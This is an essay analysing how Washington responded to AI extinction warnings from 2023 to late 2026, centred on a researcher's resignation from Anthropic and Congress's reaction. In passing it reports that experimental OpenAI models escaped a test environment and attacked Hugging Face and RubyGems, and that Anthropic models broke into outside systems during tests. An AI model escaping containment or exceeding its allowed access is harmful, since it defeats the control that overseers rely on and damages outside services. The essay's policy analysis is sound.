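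The argument over the letter came up at a White House press briefing within days. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, wrote in Time magazine that the letter's proposed six-month pause was too weak and that everyone on Earth would die if someone built superhuman AI under present conditions. On March 30 a Fox News reporter asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about this prediction. Some people laughed, and Jean-Pierre replied that the government was already working on AI's risks. At a Senate hearing on May 16, Altman testified beside Gary Marcus, a scientist who had signed the letter, and the witnesses discussed the proposed pause.

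After the extinction statement came out on May 30, the question of extinction reached "some surprising tables," as *Big bang, low bar* put it. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said that the reports would worry people and that his government was looking at the matter very carefully. A reporter soon asked Jean-Pierre about extinction too. All three witnesses at a Senate hearing that July had signed the statement, and in September the president of the European Commission quoted it to the European Parliament.

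This sequence suggests that coverage gave politicians a reason to speak, and Sunak's reply explicitly addressed what the public had read. But he had already discussed existential threats with the heads of AI companies six days before the statement. Senator Richard Blumenthal had raised the threat to humanity at the May hearing by quoting Altman's earlier writing. Some signatories also didn't need press coverage to get meetings with these officials. The statement probably made it easier to publicly discuss a danger that officials had begun to hear about in private.

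The attention didn't last. At the Paris summit in February 2025, policymakers moved away from existential risk, which Brookings welcomed because it thought other harms were more urgent. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction haven't mobilized the public for long. It suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see what extinction has to do with their own lives.

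Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Some of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which runs such campaigns, so they have a stake in the findings.

### Do extinction stories crowd out other harms?

In June 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." Many critics of the extinction statement also worried that such talk distracts from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this worry in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, between February and June 2024.

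Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about existential risk. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across subjects.

People who read about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't become less convinced that AI could cause immediate harm, and in the first experiment they became slightly more convinced. In the second experiment, however, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline result after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The third experiment, which was larger, found no such drop.

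This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses, at least in the minutes after they read them. But people can worry about an additional risk without worrying less about others, whereas legislators who spend time on one risk have less time for the rest.

Suppose a Senate subcommittee plans six hearings on AI in a year. If stories about extinction persuade its chair to spend three of them on loss of control, only three remain for hiring software, deepfakes and privacy, even if every member worries about those as much as before. If the stories persuade the chair to add three hearings instead, the other subjects lose nothing. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't show which happens. Members of Congress have kept introducing bills about other harms, but sponsoring a bill takes much less of their time than holding a hearing.

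Crowding out may also happen earlier, in the news itself. The evening news in Eisensee and Strömberg's study lasted half an hour on most networks, so a long story about the Olympics left less time for one about a flood. Space is also limited on a front page, though much less so on a website. Researchers could look for crowding out in Congress by counting the questions that senators asked about discrimination, privacy and extinction at AI hearings before and after May 30, 2023.

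### Where reporters work and whom they know

A technology reporter in San Francisco may know engineers socially, and would naturally write more about what new models can do and what frightens the people who build them. A political reporter in Washington, who has lunch with congressional aides, would naturally write more about bills and lobbying. Campante and Do found that newspapers closer to a state capital cover its politics more.

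There is little evidence that a reporter's location affects AI coverage. The content studies compare outlets, sources and subjects, so they can't separate the effect of location from that of an outlet's habits. Some of their results are evidence against a large effect of location. British outlets relied heavily on industry in 2018 despite being thousands of miles from Silicon Valley, and the newspapers that were more critical than expected were on three continents. Companies also generate much of the news about AI, and their press officers will talk to reporters in any city.

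Reporters' personal contacts could matter more than location, but it isn't obvious whether they make coverage more or less critical. A reporter who depends on a lab's employees for scoops may hesitate to criticize the lab. But those employees may also tell the reporter in private about fears that the press office wouldn't mention.

A fairer test would follow reporters who moved between Washington and San Francisco while working for the same outlet, and compare whom they quoted and which risks they covered before and after the move. Editors may send reporters to San Francisco because interest in AI is already growing, so the study would also have to track colleagues who didn't move.

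## A test case: Washington in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026, members of Congress responded to a warning about human extinction faster and more publicly than they had to any earlier one, though AI developers were as far from Washington as ever. The four views imply different things about who should have noticed such a warning, who should have believed it and whether a law should have followed. The events from July to late November are therefore a reasonable test of them.

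### Before the resignation

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had escaped a secure test environment, reached the internet and worked together to attack Hugging Face, according to Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that hundreds of AI agents took part. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that by early August, Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

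Two House bills on frontier models followed within days, and then Congress left for its August recess. Many people at the labs wanted the government to do more. In July, more than 1,100 lab employees, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter asking for government help with tools to pace AI development (Lichtenberg 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

Activists in Washington were angry about other issues. On August 10, more than 30 students rallied at OpenAI's office near the White House, and police arrested 13 of them. The students complained about jobs, drinking water and the industry's money in politics, according to Common Dreams' *'Stop Stealing Our Future'* (2026).

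In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no one is prepared" for what will happen if machine intelligence keeps improving so quickly. Sam Altman said that handling the risks "could go very wrong," according to The Washington Times (2026). Neither statement drew a reaction like the later one.

### Eight days in September

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday, September 8. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of data. The Wall Street Journal reported his decision just before 8 p.m., and within 20 minutes he had explained it on X. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives," and that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the decade is over. He also said that executives and senior researchers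 choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

Several current employees backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He also said he thought the risk from present models was low.

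Members of Congress began responding the next day:

- Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session on AI.
- Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a regulatory agency like those for nuclear energy and airplanes.
- Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wanted urgent talks with China on safety rules.
- Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told Altman that a Senate subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face breach.
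- Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, invited other senators to a private briefing the following week.

It is hard to say how many politicians joined in. One count had seven senators, 13 representatives and two governors calling for regulation in response to Coxon's post. The 20 legislators made up about 4% of Congress. Only three of the 22 politicians were Republicans, so "bipartisan" was accurate but overstated Republican support. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that by Friday dozens of members were calling for urgent action, again mostly Democrats.

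On Saturday, September 12, Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed with him. Demis Hassabis supported the essay but thought the details needed work, according to Business Standard's *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because of "everything happening with safety." Amodei suggested letting the largest companies coordinate their approach, which they could not do without legal risk under antitrust law. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), writing from the left in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, saw this as the start of a cartel and thought the companies' finances might be the real reason for slowing down.

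The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on Tuesday, September 15. Sanders and the Trump ally Steve Bannon both criticized technology "oligarchs" and called for laws to slow AI down. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, the program also included Coxon, the head of a teachers' union, an archbishop, two actors and a mother whose son had died by suicide after talking to a chatbot. House Democrats met privately that day to discuss AI, and Sanders's briefing for senators was scheduled for the next day.

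### What Trump and Johnson said

President Trump rejected the warning. On September 14 he wrote that AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX," and that the only guardrail the technology needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT," as Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reported. A week later he said that robots would not be attacking anyone soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

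These posts are an imperfect guide to what Trump's administration would do. He had earlier said he favored kill switches, and in June his officials had taken two Anthropic models offline. Vice President JD Vance said on September 15 that companies "building Frankenstein" should stop on their own. By October an administration task force, the Super Intelligence Force, was developing a process for companies to report incidents.

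House Speaker Mike Johnson justified holding back by telling CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people at the frontier to understand AI, and that any regulation had to be a partnership with the companies. People who think distance from AI development hides its risks from policymakers usually want to fix Washington's ignorance, but Johnson used that ignorance as a reason to leave the matter to the developers who were asking for help. Ted Lieu replied that by this logic Congress could never oversee medicine, energy or airplanes, according to Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech*.

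*Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that Johnson also told NBC he would call the House back for a vote "if we had the solution." He had a point, because the members who wanted to act wanted very different measures. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. A bill under negotiation in the Senate would reportedly let the government ask a court to block a model's release, while one from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would force companies to submit models for government testing. The industry was also divided. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate Commerce Committee's talks, while Anthropic and AI safety groups feared the talks would let companies police themselves.

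Disagreement can't fully explain why the House did so little, though. Its leaders could have held hearings on the rival bills in September, but they sent members home to campaign.

### From the White House meeting to the midterms

On September 29, Trump, Vance and technology executives gathered in Washington for an event celebrating a "Golden Age," with a meeting on AI planned for later that day. OpenAI was holding its annual developer conference in San Francisco the same day. Curi and Fried (2026) reported in *The AI industry's contradictions take center stage* that Altman was giving the main speech there, so the company's president, Greg Brockman, volunteered to go to Washington. This is one of the few points in the story where distance clearly mattered, and it only changed which executive came.

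By then, members of Congress who wanted to regulate AI had plenty of contact with the companies and were getting tired of them. People familiar with the meetings told Curi and Fried that company officials welcomed the idea of regulation but were often unhelpful about the details. Khanna said he had lost trust in OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach and after the company withdrew from a hearing. A senior Democratic aide said OpenAI could always be reached by phone, but found the industry slow and indecisive about what it wanted.

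The complaints grew in October. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, told Curi that it was hard to imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans." Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei to complain about "panic-inducing commentary." Anthropic had annoyed officials by disclosing its incidents late. It then proposed a safety bill that would override state AI laws, though it had earlier opposed doing so unless strict federal rules replaced them. A senior policy official at the company had to walk back parts of the proposal. Some of the lawmakers and advisers Curi interviewed were pro-AI and wished the executives would stop talking about catastrophe.

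Executives who tell Congress little about the dangers of AI may therefore look later as if they hid them, but politicians who have to answer to frightened voters resent executives who say a lot.

Democrats won the midterms on November 3. It is uncertain how much AI contributed to the result. Polls before the election suggested that voters were wary of AI but did not rank it high among the issues deciding their votes, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The exit poll that Lau, Frame and colleagues cite found more concern, but it covered data centers as well as AI, so it is weak evidence of how many people voted because of Coxon's warning.

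In September, many Democrats described AI as a job for 2027. Representative Joe Morelle of New York called it "one of our top priorities in the next Congress." Lieu and Senator Ruben Gallego each wanted a select committee on AI, and Solender found that most Democrats seemed to like the idea. One senior Democrat supported it because the committee could "do that work for me." But after the election, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it. By late November, Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and the main House bills were still in committee.

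### The warnings that Congress mostly ignored

Lichtenberg points out that since 2023, more senior and better-known people had been saying roughly what Coxon said. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, as did Jan Leike, who helped lead the company's work on controlling superintelligence. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

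A few weeks later, on June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed human extinction among the possible dangers, but their requests were narrower: anonymous ways to raise concerns, an end to contracts that barred criticism, and no retaliation against employees who went public. One of the signers, William Saunders, testified that September before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, alongside three other former insiders. So Congress did hear the warning in 2024, but more than three months later and with a much smaller audience.

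| Warning | After the Hugging Face breach? | Most Americans against data centers? | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike resigns from OpenAI, May 2024 | No | No | 6.1 million |
| "Right to warn" letter, June 2024 | No | No | No count |
| Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic, February 2026 | No | Opinion was turning | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| 1,100 employees' letter, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No count |
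| Coxon resigns from Anthropic, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Over 100 million within days |

San Francisco was 2,400 miles from Washington on every one of these dates, so geographic distance can't account for the difference between them.

Social distance probably did shrink. OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, to $2.22 million, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own, to $3.53 million, according to Common Dreams' *Big AI is Blitzing Washington*. OpenAI opened its Washington office in May. For most of the past decade, the industry had treated the city as "an afterthought," according to The Business Times' *How Silicon Valley brought its AI fight to Washington*. Coxon didn't go through lobbyists or a Washington office, though someone who blames distance could argue that the industry's added contact with Congress made members readier to listen. He went to a newspaper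 and posted on a website that anyone in Congress could have read just as easily in 2024.

### What made this one different

One explanation is that politicians were finally hearing from someone who builds the technology. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the Wall Street Journal that this was "the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher." That is only loosely true, since Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had testified in 2023 and Saunders in 2024, though most members of Congress weren't in the room. Coxon added the claim that developers are more frightened in private than they admit, which bears directly on the suspicion that their warnings are marketing. Hubinger still worked at the company, and his reply made Coxon's claim harder to dismiss.

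Coxon also resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have begun to vest, and told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (*Scoop*, 2026). Someone who only wanted to raise the company's value would have had good reason to wait. The timing is weaker evidence of his sincerity than it first looks, because he had been there just four months and still held shares in OpenAI. Financial sacrifice also can't explain the contrast with 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the "right to warn" letter, had refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI when he left, even though he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take them away.

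The Hugging Face breach did not set off a rush in Congress by itself, and neither did the employees' letter that followed. Hawley and Blumenthal both wrote to Altman about the breach, but not until the week of Coxon's resignation, seven weeks after OpenAI had disclosed it. Once senators were paying attention, the breach made a vague fear specific and gave them something definite to investigate. On September 11, the Wall Street Journal renewed interest in the story by reporting that OpenAI's agents had attacked another software service, RubyGems, two months before the Hugging Face breach.

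Television probably did more to spread the alarm than to start it. By the time PBS News Hour covered the resignation on Wednesday evening, the post already had more than 70 million views. Fox News and CNN interviewed Coxon around the same time, when several members of Congress had already made proposals. Politicians also reacted on television. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the danger "scary stuff" on a daytime talk show.

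Activists had been preparing for a moment like this for years. Jeffrey Ladish, founder of the research group Palisade Research, had already appeared in a viral video with Sanders about superhuman AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the trailer for a documentary featuring him had 5.8 million views by April. Sanders was calling for a ban on superintelligence before Coxon resigned. The Pro-Human Assembly, with its senators, actors and clergy, must also have taken more than a week to prepare. When Coxon's post spread, the bills, speakers and venue were already in place. OpenAI's Chris Lehane used Kingdon's term: "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it."

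The public had also turned against data centers. Lichtenberg cites three sets of polls in which opinion moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 77% of respondents in one survey worried that data centers would raise electricity rates. People who already disliked the industry had more reason to share a post accusing it of risking their lives.

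Chance may account for a surprising amount of the remaining difference. Lichtenberg describes information cascades, in which people copy what others visibly believe instead of using their own judgment. Suppose 100,000 people see a post directly, and every 1,000 viewers bring in 900 new ones, who bring in others at the same rate. The post ends up with a million views, about as many as Sharma's. If every 1,000 viewers bring in 999 instead, it ends up with 100 million. An 11% increase in how many new viewers each person brings in makes the audience a hundred times larger. Coxon's argument therefore didn't have to be much better than Sharma's, and the size of his audience is very little evidence of whether he was right.

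The most plausible account combines several of these. The breach and the unpopularity of data centers had made many people receptive by July. A simple, frightening statement from one named person, quickly endorsed by colleagues, then drew the attention that a letter with 1,100 signatures had not. There has been only one episode of each kind, so nobody can say how much each factor mattered.

### The charge of coordination

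David Sacks and Cruz shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own, and he told Fox News that he had not coordinated his resignation with anyone.

The fullest version of the accusation was an opinion piece in The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, that called the episode "an op." Within 15 minutes of Coxon's post, officers of three groups that favor restrictions on AI had shared it. All three groups, or their affiliates, had received money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, on the advice of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The grants listed in the piece come to about $5 million. The piece also pointed to the newspaper article that was ready before the post, and to a photograph of Coxon on the website of a British political group. Crozier (2026) made a related charge in *Anthropic allies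 are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

There are two accusations here, and one is much more believable than the other. Coxon clearly planned the publicity, since he gave the story to a newspaper in advance, and he may well have told friends in AI safety what was coming. The quick sharing is consistent with that, but also with people who follow AI for a living seeing a major article and looking for its subject's account. If sympathetic groups did help him, that would explain some of the post's reach, but it would not affect whether developers privately fear extinction.

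The other accusation is that Anthropic used Coxon to bring about regulation that would hurt its rivals. But Coxon had just accused the company of acting irresponsibly, weeks before it planned to sell shares to the public, and worry about AI contributed to a fall in stock markets the following Monday. A company might accept that harm in exchange for favorable laws, but it would be a strange risk to take, and the grants to nonprofits aren't evidence that Anthropic took it.

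Cruz was suspicious of the source of the warnings, but he was helping to negotiate a safety bill in the same days that he shared the posts about Coxon.

### How the four views did

| View | Attention | Belief | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance hides the risk | Partly right | Mixed | Wrong, if awareness was supposed to be enough |
| Developers and donors are too close | Partly right | Little evidence | Fairly well supported |
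| Alarm is a local belief that distance filters | Mostly wrong | Partly right | Unclear |
| Politics decides | Right about timing, weaker on the trigger | Fairly well supported | Right so far |

The view that distance hides the risk is strongest at explaining why Washington paid attention, because an insider's account of what his colleagues privately feared set off the reaction. It doesn't easily explain why the same fear had drawn so little notice when Hinton, Musk and Amodei expressed it in public. Members of Congress from near the labs also did not obviously react first. Khanna represents part of Silicon Valley, but Luna, Hawley, Sanders and Van Hollen come from four states far from it.

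A few politicians seem to have changed their minds. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan and a Trump ally, said Amodei's essay had convinced him that "we must slow down development." He was running in a swing state, where expressing alarm may also have helped his campaign. Trump and Johnson, the two people best placed to block a law, knew what the developers were saying and rejected it, so a lack of information wasn't the obstacle in their case.

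Critics of the industry's closeness to government can point to Johnson, who wanted the companies to help write the rules and thought they could police themselves in the meantime. Groups with wealthy donors also helped spread the alarm. But if companies controlled policy, Amodei, Altman and Musk should have had more success when they asked the government to help slow development. Trump called the danger a hoax even though Brockman had given $25 million to a pro-Trump super PAC. The part of the industry that wanted to be left alone, including Sacks and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, got its way. It is hard to tell whether they persuaded Trump or already agreed with him.

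The idea that distance filters out beliefs local to AI developers was least accurate about attention. Members of Congress hardly noticed a careful letter from 1,100 employees, then rushed to respond to a viral post that contained no new experiment or data. Distance may even have increased the alarm, because the two groups speak differently. That difference normally makes a warning harder to follow, but it made this one more frightening. Axios noted that inside a lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside heard it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety give one-in-ten odds of disaster.

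The filter was more effective at keeping policymakers from believing the warnings. One senior House Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Whether that skepticism was wise depends on how dangerous AI turns out to be, which events in Washington that autumn could not settle.

The view that politics is decisive explains the most. Reactions largely followed party lines, the election shaped the urgency and the delay, and the House passed a mild bill on data centers while leaving the bills on frontier models in committee. The view explains less well what triggered the reaction. People who hold it tend to expect Congress to ignore the risk until a visible disaster, but in September dozens of members acted as though one had happened, though nobody had died.

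It could also turn out to be wrong about the law. Democrats who promised to make AI a priority will have more power in January 2027, but any bill they pass will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Basu thought agreement unlikely before early 2029, whoever controlled Congress. If Trump signs a law on frontier models without a disaster first, persuasion will have overcome part of what looked like a fixed political obstacle in 2026.
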